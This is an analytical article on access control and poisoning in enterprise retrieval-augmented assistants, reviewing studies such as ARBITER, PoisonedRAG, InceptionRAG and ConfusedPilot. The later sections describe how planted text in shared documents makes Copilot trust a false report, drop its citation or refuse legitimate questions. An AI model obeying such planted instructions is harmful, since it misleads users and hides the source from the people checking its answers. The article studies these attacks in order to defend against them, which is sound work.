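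In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) set out to show what happens when such a filter has a bug. Their test store held 50,000 documents belonging to 20 tenants. One version searched the vectors first, looked up permissions in a second table and combined the results in application code. The other ran a single PostgreSQL query that included the permission condition. The first version leaked on two of 1,000 queries (0.2%), and the second on none.

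The difference in counts is too small to prove much, and both leaks came from a simulated fault, so the rate depends on the fault the researchers chose. Neither version used a real vector database product. The paper does describe a real hazard, an unnoticed filter bug in application code. But its claim that nobody can forget the filter in the single-query version goes too far, because the filter in the printed query is an ordinary WHERE clause that a developer could leave out. Row-level security, which the paper also recommends, would close that gap.

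They also write that vector databases have no built-in access control and that applications typically filter the results after the search. Arceo and Narsing, by contrast, list two vector databases, Qdrant and Milvus, among the systems that can apply a condition during the search, as can PostgreSQL with its vector extension.

Most of this evidence comes from people testing their own designs. Liu and colleagues had some concern about the independence of the evaluation in 109 of their 118 studies. The tests establish that a correct filter, in any of the first three positions in the table, keeps forbidden text out of the prompt. They can't show how often a company's filter is correct, because each test used clean labels.

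### Letting a language model decide

All the filters so far are deterministic, so the same user, document and labels always produce the same decision. A language model could instead judge from a document's meaning whether a user should see it. This would help with documents that have poor labels or none, and administrators could describe a role in a paragraph of plain English.

*ARBITER* (Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, built from small models that run on a company's own machines. The model works out which roles might reasonably ask a question and blocks it if the user's role isn't among them. The system adds the role to the question before searching, which favours suitable documents without excluding any. The model then writes an answer, a second model checks it against the retrieved text, and a final filter judges whether the user's role may see it.

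The test used spell descriptions from the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons because they have clear access rules. The store held 603 descriptions, each labelled with the classes of character that may use the spell, such as wizard or cleric. Of 389 questions, 261 came from users who should have been refused and 128 from users who should have had an answer. For example, a wizard asking how Cure Wounds works should be refused, because healing spells belong to clerics and paladins. The comparison system used a static filter that selected only documents with a label that exactly matched the user's role, then passed them to the same model.

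Lorenzo and colleagues report accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, and the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The reported figures are consistent only if precision is the share of blocked questions that should have been blocked, and recall is the share of forbidden questions that the system blocked. With Qwen2.5-14B, the best of four models, ARBITER reached an accuracy of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.89. The static filter reached an accuracy of 0.91 and an F1 of 0.93 with the same model, and its F1 was 0.93 to 0.94 with all four.

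Most of the small gap between ARBITER and the static filter comes from forbidden questions that were let through, the more serious kind of error. Based on the published precision and recall, ARBITER let through about 24 of the 261 forbidden questions, compared with about 5 for the static filter, or nearly five times as many. ARBITER wrongly refused about 35 of the 128 legitimate questions, and the static filter about 30.

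Lorenzo and colleagues trace the static filter's errors mainly to two parts of the system other than the permission check. The search discarded any document with a cosine score below 0.5, so some permitted documents never reached the model. The model also sometimes answered from its training, as when a paladin asked about Conjure Animals, a spell that paladins can't use. The researchers had deliberately chosen a game that public models know well. A model is unlikely to have learned the example company's salary list in training, so a static filter would probably leak less there than in this test.

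When only the finished answer was checked, the results depended heavily on the model. Recall was 0.87 with Qwen2.5-14B but 0.44 with DeepSeek-r1, so with DeepSeek-r1 more than half of the forbidden questions received an answer. A company that changed its model could therefore weaken its protection even if its access rules stayed the same. Lorenzo and colleagues didn't measure how much the extra model calls slow the assistant down, and they advise caution where rules must hold absolutely, as with classified documents.

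Other learned filters also depend on wording. Liu and colleagues cite a corporate confidentiality filter whose recall fell to 74.35% when users left the project's name out of their questions. Another system, which used a model to screen for attempts to extract personal data, stopped the attempts in English, but 7.5% succeeded in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili. A group filter would make the same decision in all three languages, because it doesn't use the text of the question.

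*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), an essay on enforcing permissions before the search, leaves the decision on each request to deterministic software outside the model. In this approach, models can help people draft, analyse and review access policies, while humans are responsible for what the policies are meant to do.

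## What a filter guarantees about sensitive documents

If a correct filter keeps forbidden text out of the prompt, it seems to follow that the assistant can't reveal that text. The conclusion needs more than a correct filter, though, and research on the subject is often vague about what it needs. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 72 papers on privacy in RAG and found that few of them specify which kind of leak they guard against. Written out in full, the argument for confidentiality has four premises:

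1. The permissions record who should see each document.
2. Only documents that the user may read enter the prompt.
3. The model holds no restricted content in its weights, the numbers that it learned in training.
4. Nothing else that the user sees depends on restricted documents.

Therefore, the assistant's answers can't reveal restricted documents to the user.

Premises 2 to 4 amount to a claim that the user would see exactly the same thing if the restricted documents had never existed. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines a weaker, statistical version. The search adds random noise to the relevance scores before picking the top k, so that including any one document makes little difference to what a user can observe. But the noise also affects documents the user is allowed to read, which should influence the answer. A group filter leaves those documents alone and aims to remove the influence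 of restricted documents completely.

Premise 2 fails when the filter has a bug or uses outdated labels, but the other three premises can fail even when the filter works perfectly.

### Files that were open but hard to find

Premise 1 fails when documents are overshared, meaning that their permissions are broader than the owner or the organisation intends. In a comic sketch posted on TikTok on 1 December 2026, an employee called Brenda asks Copilot to help write her first-quarter goals. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests that she plan around her job ending in February. John (2026) reports in the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that security researchers already see real cases like this.

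Microsoft says Copilot follows each user's permissions, but it also calls oversharing one of the most common risks companies face when they introduce Copilot, and publishes a plan for cleaning it up. These statements are consistent because, if Brenda's company had saved the restructuring file on a site open to all staff, Copilot could have shown it to any of them while following the permissions exactly. John lists the usual causes of oversharing as sites shared with the whole company, public links, and access through groups that nobody has reviewed in years.

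Such files often stayed private because they were hard to find. An employee who may read 60,000 files would need 1,000 hours to spend a minute on each, and would first have to suspect there was something to find. An assistant searches all 60,000 for every question, including unrelated ones such as Brenda's request for help with her goals.

Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that companies built their permission systems assuming that enough friction would deter curious people, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired". At a conference in Sydney, Dennis Xu, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, similarly called overshared documents a known risk that AI amplifies, according to Mediafax's *Motivul incredibil pentru care un analist recomandă să nu utilizăm inteligența artificială*.

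In People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, Bargury concludes that restricting access can't keep up, and compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to a game of "Whac-a-Mole". He advises companies to assume that agents will find such data, and to concentrate on detecting this and reacting fast. Zenity's business is policing AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in that conclusion. His argument is strongest for agents that operate a person's own computer, where they can come across data that no search index covers. It is weaker for an assistant that can only search an index, because correcting one ACL protects the file against every later question, while monitoring detects the problem after somebody has read the answer. But Bargury is right that the work never ends, because employees share new files every day.

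When documents are overshared, the filter still guarantees that the assistant reveals only what the ACLs permit, but not that the ACLs match anyone's current intentions.

### The right group but the wrong purpose

An ACL can match its owner's intentions and still be too coarse. Suppose four HR managers at the example company each look after certain departments, and the ACL on every personnel file lists HR. All four can then read a doctor's note about an electrician's back injury. The manager who arranges the electrician's sick leave needs the note, but the group filter gives the same access to a manager who is merely curious about a neighbour.

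The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, explains the difference. It judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting and describes each flow by five parameters: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the principle under which it passes. In the example, the company's store sends medical information about the electrician to an HR manager, on the understanding that HR will use it to arrange leave. The flow is appropriate only if all five parameters fit the norms. If the manager used the same note to decide the electrician's bonus, only the last parameter would change, but the flow would violate the norms. A group filter would not catch this because it checks the recipient but not the purpose.

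Thornton and colleagues built the theory into their gate by adding a relationship condition to the role check. Each document's label lists the roles that may receive it and a sensitivity tier, such as "internal", "clinical" or "employment". A separate record, the assignment relation, lists the people each user is responsible for. Let r(u) be the user's role in the current setting, R(d) the roles that the label permits, s(d) the person the document concerns, and M(u) the people assigned to the user. The gate permits a read when

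r(u) ∈ R(d) and (d is public or internal, or s(d) ∈ M(u)).

A user's role sets the limit of what they may see, and an assignment establishes their need to know. Public and internal documents concern the organisation rather than a person, so they need no assignment. Under this rule, of the four HR managers, only the one assigned to the electrician could open the electrician's file.

In the researchers' invented clinic, 626 of the 2,520 pairs of user and document passed the role check, but 367 of those failed the relationship condition because the user was not assigned to the person concerned. A filter that checked only roles would therefore have released a document in 367 cases where the policy withheld it, compared with 259 where the policy allowed the release. These proportions depend on how the researchers constructed their users and documents, so they don't predict what a real clinic would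 find.

The gate also implements only part of the theory, because it uses the role and the assignment in place of a separate test of purpose. The HR manager assigned to the electrician could still request the doctor's note to decide the bonus, and the gate would release it because it doesn't check the wording of requests. Checking the wording would not help much, since a dishonest manager could give a different reason. The labels also apply to whole documents, so the gate must release or withhold all of a record that contains both a diagnosis and a billing code. The company also has to keep the assignments current, since an outdated one makes the gate enforce the wrong rule.

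### What a model learned from company files

Premise 3 usually holds for a company that uses a model trained on public text, because the model has never processed the company's private files. It can fail if the company fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on the company's own documents so that it learns their vocabulary, formats and facts. The group filter has no effect on those facts because they are already in the model before any search begins.

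Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper by researchers at Microsoft, give the example of an employee outside HR who uses a model fine-tuned on HR's pay policies. The model may reveal the policies in its own words, in reply to an ordinary question, without reproducing any sentence from the files. Bhatt and colleagues consider the usual defences and find each of them insufficient:

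- Removing names and personal details from the training files doesn't protect a strategy paper, which may contain no personal details.
- Software that scans the answers can't tell whether a sentence derives from a training file that this particular user may not read.
- Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single training example, protects examples one at a time. A pay policy may run through dozens of files, and protecting all of them together would need so much noise that the model would be of little use.

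Training the model to refuse doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues point out that a refusal shows only that the model followed a policy, and the model may still have the knowledge.

Bhatt and colleagues propose that a company should give a fine-tuned model only to people who may read every document in its training set. Nobody can then learn anything from the model that they could not have read directly. But adding users can reduce the number of documents available for training. If the example company wants one model for all 1,000 people, the training set can include only the 2,000 documents that contractors may read.

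To find a good compromise, the researchers look for a set of users and a set of documents such that every user in the first may read every document in the second. Mathematicians call this a biclique. Finding the largest one is computationally hard, so their method takes each distinct ACL as a starting group, collects the documents that the whole group may read, adds anyone else who may read all of them, and keeps the candidate with the most pairs of user and document. With invented figures, the candidates at the example company might be:

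| Users | Documents that all of them may read | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 people | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |
| The 980 employees who aren't contractors | 30,000 | 29,400,000 |
| The 50 people in Finance | 40,000 | 2,000,000 |

The method would choose the model for 980 employees, which would contain nothing restricted to Finance. An administrator who wants a Finance model can instead name the group and let the software select the documents. Microsoft offers an initial version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on a customer's files. The rule depends on premise 1, because if the ACLs give people too much access, the model will too. The company must also withdraw the model from anyone who loses access to even one of the training documents.

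Access control can also apply to a model's weights. In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) keep a base model fixed and train a separate adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each access domain. A domain is a set of records that require the same credentials. When a user sends a question, the system looks up the user's domains and switches on only the matching adapters. A salesperson's answer therefore doesn't use the adapter trained on Finance's files. Like a group filter on documents, this method needs an accurate record of who belongs to which group.

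Many people belong to several domains, and Jayaraman and colleagues tested three ways of serving them. Activate switches on several adapters at once, Merge combines finished adapters into one, and Union trains a new adapter on the combined data. The tests used two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and public datasets divided into 3 to 10 domains each. One measure was the difference in accuracy between the right adapter and a wrong one. For users with two domains, the difference on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, was 0.20 with Activate, 0.18 with Merge and 0.59 with Union, using the Llama model. The figures for Activate and Merge were low because the adapters interfered with each other, which made the answers worse for authorized users.

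Union works best but needs the most training, because each combination of domains needs its own adapter. A company with four domains could need up to 15 adapters, and one with 20 domains over a million, although Jayaraman and colleagues expect far fewer combinations in real use. A group filter on documents handles a new combination of groups without any training. It also applies ACL changes as soon as the index updates, while an adapter keeps what it has learned until somebody retrains it.

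Researchers disagree about how well adapters separate domains, and they have interpreted the same kind of test in opposite ways. Jayaraman and colleagues tested whether they could recognise the training data of whichever adapter was active, and took near-perfect scores on most datasets as evidence that the adapters were distinct. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on merged adapters and took even a score of about 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, as a sign that merging doesn't provide strict isolation. The training data of an adapter that has learned its domain well is easy to recognise, which is good if only the right people can use the adapter and bad if others can. Neither result shows whether a salesperson could extract Finance's data through a Sales adapter.

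*DOMBA*, a proposal for combining models with different access levels, notes that a separate model for each level may perform poorly because each has too little training data. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues against strict partitions on the grounds that restricted knowledge is almost impossible to separate from a model's general abilities without damaging the model. This objection matters less for adapters, which leave the base model unchanged, than for attempts to isolate knowledge a model has already learned. For most companies, it is simpler to fine-tune only on documents that every user of the model may read, and to use search for confidential files.

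### Scores, caches and refusals

Premise 4 covers everything the user sees besides the text of retrieved documents. Relevance scores are one example. Many assistants combine vector search with keyword search, and a standard keyword method, BM25, gives more weight to rare words. A common form of the weight is

w(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)),

where N is the number of documents in the store and n is the number that contain the word t. If the engine counts over the whole store, n includes documents that the user may not read.

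Suppose a contractor at the example company suspects that a secret project has the code name Falcon. The contractor uploads a file that contains "Falcon" once, searches for the word, and checks the file's score. If no other document contains the word, then n = 1 and the weight is about 11.1. If 12 restricted documents also contain it, n = 13 and the weight is about 8.9. The contractor can compare the result with the score for a made-up word to learn that hidden files mention Falcon, and roughly how many, even though the search returned only the contractor's own file.

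*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* describes how attackers who can both send queries and add documents can carry out this type of attack on search systems that rank documents before filtering them. Filtering first removes the weakness only if the engine also counts words over the permitted documents alone. Separate indexes for each group do this automatically. The cosine score doesn't depend on other documents, since it is calculated from only the question and one document. Assistants that don't display scores reveal less, but n may still affect the order of their results.

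A filter's guarantee can also depend on the cache. To save time, an assistant may store its answers and reuse them when somebody asks a similar question. If it matches questions by wording alone, a contractor could receive an answer that the assistant wrote for the finance director from Finance's files. The cache therefore has to check the new user's permissions against the documents behind each stored answer, or keep separate answers for each set of permissions.

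Refusals can also reveal information. If the assistant tells Brenda that she has no permission to open "Restructuring Final V3", she learns the most important fact in the file from its title. In the design by Thornton and colleagues, the gate can withhold a document silently or give the model the reason. Withholding it silently is safer, because a model given the reason can repeat it to the user. But then an employee with a legitimate need for the file won't know that it exists or that they should request access.

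Sometimes the fact that a company holds a document is itself confidential. In a membership inference attack, somebody who already has a copy of a document questions the assistant to find out whether the company's store contains it too. A supplier with a leaked draft of a takeover agreement might want to know whether the example company is a party to it. *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) describes an attack that needs only a few ordinary-looking questions, because retrieved documents leave detectable traces in the answers. Its tests used public datasets and open models, not commercial products. *E-MIA* (2026) describes an attack that uses exam-style questions to test whether the system can access details specific to the document. A group filter is a good defence against both, since a document that never enters the prompt can't leave traces in the answer. The filter doesn't protect against somebody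 who is allowed to search the document but isn't supposed to know where it came from.

### A salary worked out from permitted documents

Permitted documents can themselves carry restricted information. Suppose every employee at the example company may read these three:

| Document | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Cost summary, March | Annual pay in Legal: $1,350,000 for 15 people |
| Cost summary, June | Annual pay in Legal: $1,262,000 for 14 people |
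| Staff newsletter, May | Maria Lind has left Legal, and nobody has replaced her |

Only HR may read the salary file. A project manager preparing a budget asks the assistant why Legal's costs fell in the spring. The assistant retrieves three documents and replies that annual pay fell by $88,000 after Maria Lind left. If nobody else's pay changed, Lind's salary was $88,000.

Premises 2 and 3 hold because the salary file never entered the prompt and the model never trained on it. Deleting the file from the store would not change the answer. Premise 4 fails because a clerk in Finance used the salaries to calculate the cost summaries, so two documents that everyone may read contain figures derived from the restricted file. The project manager could have done the subtraction by hand but had no reason to put the three documents together, whereas the assistant combined them to answer an innocent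 question.

A user may be allowed to read each of several documents but not the result of combining them. People who handle classified information call this the mosaic effect. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) states the problem formally. A function f combines documents d₁, …, dⱼ, each of which the user may read, into a result r. The system then has to decide whether the user may also have r, and the permissions on the separate documents don't settle it. The paper cites an attack that split legitimate requests into subtasks that were each harmless but together violated a security policy. The attack succeeded 71% of the time across 14 business scenarios. The paper also cites a study in which AI agents identified people in anonymised interviews through web searches that were each permitted.

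The paper calls the problem unsolved in the general case. One likely reason is that there are too many combinations of documents to review. A contractor who may read 2,000 documents can combine them into about 2 million pairs and 1.3 billion groups of three. An agent may also find new documents as it works, so nobody knows in advance which ones it will combine. A company can deal with combinations it has thought of. It could publish Legal's pay only as part of a larger total, or use a rule based on reading history, like Brewer and Nash's, to keep the June summary from anyone who had read the March one. But someone would first have to notice that the two summaries and a newsletter together reveal a salary.

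## How far a poisoned document can reach

Segmentation can also limit the damage from a poisoned document, which an attacker has written or altered so that the assistant gives false answers or follows the attacker's instructions. The document can mislead a user directly only if that user's search returns it, so a group filter should protect everyone who has no permission to read it. The number of people still at risk depends on who may read the document, what they ask, and what else their searches can find.

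### Reach and expected exposure

The reach of a document d is the share of users who may read it. If U is the set of all users,

reach(d) = |{u ∈ U : G(u) ∩ A(d) ≠ ∅}| / |U|.

Suppose a salesperson at the example company writes a false memo stating that discounts of up to 30% need no approval, and shares it with Sales. The memo can reach the 200 people in Sales, or 20% of the company's 1,000 people. If an administrator adds a Finance executive to the Sales group, 201 people can retrieve it. If the memo is on a company-wide page, all 1,000 can. The filter works correctly in each case, and the ACL alone determines who can retrieve the memo. People usually choose who can read their own files, so an attacker can reach everyone with access to the most widely shared place where they may post.

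Most people who could retrieve the memo never will, because they never ask about discounts. *RAG Security and Privacy* counts a poisoning attack as successful if the search returns a poisoned document for one chosen question. Summing over users extends that idea to a whole company. The expected exposure of d is

exposure(d) = Σ P(d enters u's top k), summed over all u ∈ U,

where the probability covers the questions that user u asks in some period, such as a month. If the filter works, the probability is zero for anyone who may not read d, so exposure can't exceed the number of readers.

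Suppose 30% of salespeople ask one question about discounts in a month, and the memo makes the top five four times out of five. Each salesperson then has a 24% chance of receiving it, and the expected exposure is 48 people. If the memo were on a company-wide page, the other 800 employees could find it too, but perhaps only 2% of them would ask about discounts, which adds about 13 people. A false memo on travel expenses would be different, because everybody claims expenses. If 30% of the whole company asked about them, the figures would be:

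| Subject of the false memo | Exposure if only Sales may read it | Exposure on a company-wide page |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 48 | 61 |
| Travel expenses | 48 | 240 |

The filter cuts reach by four fifths in both rows. It cuts exposure by the same amount for the expenses memo, but by only about a fifth for the discounts memo. Group filters therefore protect least against an insider who plants a poisoned document about a subject that mainly concerns their own department.

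An experiment in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) supports the assumption that a poisoned document aimed at one question rarely turns up in the results for others. The researchers planted 100 such documents at once and then asked 100 unrelated questions. None of the planted documents entered the top five results, though with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

Exposure also weights every person equally, although the consequences of reaching them differ. Adding the Finance executive to the Sales group raises the memo's reach by only 0.1 percentage points, but she may approve budgets. Her assistant also searches Finance's files, so an attacker could use hidden instructions in a poisoned document to try to steal data through her permissions.

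### What a few planted passages can do

A search can return a poisoned document without the model giving the attacker's answer. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) treated retrieval and answering separately in what they describe as the first attack of this kind on RAG. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer but can't read the document store or query the model. The planted text must meet a retrieval condition (the search returns it for the question) and a generation condition (the model gives the false answer after reading it). Zou and colleagues wrote a separate passage for each condition and joined them, because text that only repeats the question ranks well but doesn't mislead the model.

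The attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions, a public set of real search queries, when the store held five such texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones. Zou and colleagues mention that an insider could plant such texts in a company's private store. Their result suggests that a large store gives little protection against text written to match a known question. But the test favored the attacker, because five planted texts can fill all five places in a top-five search. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a document resembling the question can displace genuine evidence before any hidden instruction takes effect.

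Later tests with fewer planted texts had lower success rates. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) reran the attack with no defence and used a judge to check whether the answers endorsed the false claim. On Natural Questions, the answers endorsed it in 42 of 100 cases with one planted text and 59 with five. On HotpotQA, whose questions often need evidence from two documents, the figures were 35 and 77.

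Newer attacks achieve more with a single text. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a method that presents the false answer as a correction. The planted text describes the old answer as once accepted, includes a made-up event that changed it, and attributes the change to made-up authorities. With one planted text per question, the method succeeded on 61–91% of questions across three datasets and four small models, compared with 22–46% for PoisonedRAG. These figures come from single runs, and results vary. On Natural Questions, a second run with the same model and search method reached 71% instead of 88%.

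*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a falsehood between two passages. In its example, one passage says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games, and the other says that the winner of those games also won the 2018 World Cup. Neither passage names the World Cup winner, but a model that reads both can wrongly conclude that it was Argentina rather than France. The planted passages also contain phrases chosen to make the model favor them over the genuine evidence. With these two passages among ten retrieved, the attack succeeded on 83–90% of questions against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash. PoisonedRAG, also limited to two passages, succeeded on 32–76%. Five filters designed to remove poisoned passages reduced the new attack's success on Natural Questions from 88% to between 29% and 72%.

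Larger models were more vulnerable, probably because they are better at connecting the two passages. The attack succeeded on only 46% of Natural Questions against the much smaller Llama-2-7B. Upgrading to a larger model could therefore increase a company's risk from this kind of poisoning.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test group filters, but two features of their attack matter for segmentation. Both passages have to reach the same prompt, so if they are in different segments, the attack can affect only people who may read both. The attacker also adjusts the phrases by asking the target system up to 25 test questions. With one fixed set of phrases for every question, the success rate against Gemini fell to 50% on Natural Questions, 65% on HotpotQA and 22% on MS-MARCO, a dataset of web searches. An attacker outside the victims' segment would get answers based on other documents, so the test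 questions would be less useful than they would be to an attacker inside it.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then took a majority vote. This broke the link between the two passages and made the attack less successful, but it also made the assistant noticeably worse at questions that need evidence from several documents.

### Why a small segment can make poisoning easier

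A group filter removes genuine documents from a user's search as well as forbidden ones, so a poisoned document has less competition. Suppose the search returns five documents, and n genuine documents deal with the topic of a question. If the poisoned document is equally likely to take any rank among them, its chance of reaching the prompt is

min(1, 5 / (n + 1)).

Suppose a search returns five documents, and a poisoned document is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 40 genuine ones on its topic. The search then has a 5 in 41 chance of returning it, or about 12%. In a segment whose members can read only four of the genuine documents, the search always returns the poisoned one because there are only five candidates. This assumes that each document is a single chunk and that documents on other topics score lower.

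The effect can outweigh the reduction in reach. If all 1,000 people at the example company could search the poisoned document and all 40 genuine ones, and each asked one question on the topic, the expected exposure would be about 122. If only Sales may read the poisoned document, and Sales may read only four of the genuine ones, all 200 salespeople receive it. The filter reduces reach from 100% to 20% but increases exposure by more than half. If only the 15 people in Legal could read the poisoned document, exposure would fall to 15, although each of them would be certain to receive it.

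These figures apply to a badly aimed poisoned document or an honest mistake, such as an outdated price list. An attacker who knows the question can write a text that ranks near the top in a store of any size, as Zou and colleagues did. Exposure then falls from nearly 1,000 to nearly 200, in line with reach, so a small segment helps careless attackers more than skilled ones.

The ToxicRAG tests give some indirect evidence, because the researchers used search indexes of very different sizes. Each index held 100 planted texts, one for each question. The last column shows how often at least one planted text would appear if the search had picked five passages at random:

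| Dataset | Genuine passages in the index | Questions with a planted text in the top five | Expected from a random pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115–127 | 100% | about 95% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 99–100% | about 87% |
| MS-MARCO | 9,139 | 66–88% | about 5% |

The ranges in the third column cover five attack methods. In the smallest index, planted texts made up nearly half of the texts the search could return, so they would have appeared in most results even if badly written. In the largest, they appeared far more often than they would have by chance, which suggests the wording worked. The datasets differ in other ways, and the count includes texts planted for a different question, so the table can't isolate the effect of index size.

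Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, tested a military control system whose store of 60 rules was as small as many company segments. For each command, the system passed the three most relevant rules to a language model. A single false rule reached the model for 17 of 20 commands, or 85%. A randomly ranked rule would have reached it about 5% of the time, so careful wording explains most of the result. The attackers knew the embedding model and filled the rule with vocabulary common to all the commands. When they added five false rules, these took an average of 2.65 of the three places.

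How the system chunks and ranks documents also affects the odds. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) notes that overlapping chunks can put a manipulated claim in the index several times, so one false paragraph could take two of the five places. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) finds that earlier attacks became unreliable when the system chunked documents and reranked the results, steps that many of the original tests left out.

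Adding keyword search to vector search helps too, at least against attackers who don't expect it. In *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), an attack tuned only for vector search succeeded 38% of the time against vector search alone and never against the combination. Attacks tuned for both succeeded 20–44% of the time. Unlike a group filter, these measures make every user less likely to retrieve a poisoned document without reducing the number of genuine documents searched.

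### ConfusedPilot: poisoning Microsoft's assistant

Most of this research uses public datasets and small test systems, but in *ConfusedPilot* (2024), RoyChowdhury and colleagues attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product, with its security features switched on. Their scenario is an invented clothing company with three employees. A regional sales manager writes a quarterly report showing that sales are rising. The sales director asks Copilot about those sales before deciding whether to expand. A saleswoman who works for the manager wants to undermine the expansion plan, so she writes a report with false, much lower figures and shares it with the others through SharePoint.

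The saleswoman needs only the ordinary right to create a document and share it with a colleague, so a correct group filter lets her report into the director's search. She can't change the manager's report or the director's permissions, and she never types anything into the director's conversation with Copilot.

The false report alone didn't work. Copilot presented both versions with links to each, and the director would probably have noticed the contradiction and asked who wrote the second report. The researchers then added a sentence or two to the report and found five ways to make it, or a deleted document, more damaging:

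1. Text claiming that the false report takes precedence over all others made Copilot answer from that report alone. The position of the text in the document didn't matter.
2. A further request not to name the source, on supposed privacy grounds, removed the link, so the director couldn't check who had written the report.
3. Text marking the report as confidential made Copilot refuse to answer any question on the topic, even though the genuine report was available.
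4. After the saleswoman deleted the false report, Copilot continued to use its figures for a short time. Its link led nowhere, so the director couldn't trace the author.
5. A confidential document that its owner had shared by mistake could still appear in answers after the owner deleted it.

In the failed attempt, the genuine report exposed the false one. If the director had been in a segment that could read only the false report, Copilot would have had nothing to compare it with, and the saleswoman would not have needed special wording. A filter that hides Finance's forecast from Sales can therefore also prevent Sales from seeing that a memo about the forecast is false.

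To measure how quickly the attacks worked, RoyChowdhury and colleagues filled SharePoint with documents generated from HotpotQA, added poisoned ones and asked Copilot the same question repeatedly until its answer changed. The precedence attack took 74 seconds with 100 genuine documents on the topic and one poisoned document, and 336 seconds with 500 genuine and five poisoned. In the same two settings, removing the citation took 213 to 623 seconds and causing a refusal took 284 to 672. With the precedence attack already in place, removing the citation took 38 to 87 seconds and causing a refusal took 57 to 104.

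Copilot kept repeating content from a deleted poisoned document for about 42 seconds and from a deleted genuine document for about 164 seconds. When the author removed only the passage, these times rose to 74 and 183 seconds. The delay occurs because the index keeps a copy of each document until its next update, so it affects genuine documents too.

One test appears to concern access control. With 500 genuine documents on the topic and five poisoned ones, the precedence attack took 336 seconds when the attacker could read all the genuine documents and 587 seconds when the attacker could read only 250. With 50 poisoned documents, the times were 406 and 615 seconds. Restricting the attacker's access slowed the attack by three to four minutes, and the paper doesn't explain why.

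The study measured how long the attack was delayed, not how well it was contained. The researchers varied what the attacker could read, but the poison's reach depends on what the victims can read. The attack succeeded in both settings, and the study didn't count how many employees received false answers. The times are for Copilot as it was in 2024, so they don't show how quickly the same attacks would work in the current product, or whether they would work at all.

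RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest checking retrieved documents for suspicious text with a tool such as Microsoft's Prompt Shield, but they warn that even accurate detectors miss some attacks and block some harmless documents. The assistant also could not ignore all instructions in retrieved text, because some are legitimate. For example, an employee might ask it to summarise a sales report by following the company's written guide to summaries.

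### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how much group filters limit how far a poisoned document can reach. The nearest evidence comes from leakage tests, such as Arceo and Narsing's. They put the hostile text in the questions, not the documents, so their test didn't cover an employee who poisons a file that colleagues are allowed to read.

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that its system retrieved no poisoned documents in tests on four datasets. The system isolates an encrypted private store from public content, rather than filtering a shared store by group. The result is reassuring about text planted outside the private store, but provides little evidence about an insider who can write to it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) claims that checking users' identities reduces the risk of corruption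 at its source. That is reasonable for outsiders who can't log in, but an insider like the saleswoman in ConfusedPilot would pass the check.

This may be partly because researchers treat access control and poisoning as separate problems. Xu and colleagues, for example, put them in different layers of defence. Their survey found only four studies mainly about protecting the document store or tracing bad answers to the documents responsible, although most of the attacks it covers begin in the store.

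To measure a poisoned document's reach, researchers could build a document store with realistic ACLs and simulate users who belong to different groups and ask different questions. They would plant one poisoned document at a time, run every user's questions with the group filter on and off, and count how many users received the document and how many received a false answer. Repeating this with large and small segments would also show whether the small-segment effect is serious in practice.

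*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) proposes a related test. In one scenario, a document that the user may read contains hidden instructions to widen the search or disclose more than the user should see. The protocol records separately whether forbidden text was selected, whether it reached the model, whether it appeared in the answer, and whether the log named the wrong boundary. It counts an attempt with missing logs as unassessable, not as a success for the defence. The test would show whether a poisoned document can breach an access boundary, but not how many people inside that boundary it affects.

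### When a victim saves the answer

A false claim can spread beyond the document that introduced it. In the ConfusedPilot scenario, the director might paste Copilot's answer into a planning paper and share the paper. Copilot can then retrieve it for other people, even if the saleswoman has deleted her report. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a cascading attack. They confirmed that they could combine two of their attacks by using the precedence attack first and then deleting the false report.

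At the example company, the false memo on discounts starts in Sales, where 200 people can retrieve it. A Finance executive who also belongs to the Sales group asks her assistant about margins and saves the answer, which repeats the claim, in a budget paper for Finance. The claim can now reach the 50 people in Finance as well, 250 in all. If an accountant repeats it in the staff newsletter, it reaches all 1,000 people at the company. Each search followed the permissions, and the original memo never left Sales. Reach should therefore be measured as the share of users who may read at least one document containing the claim.

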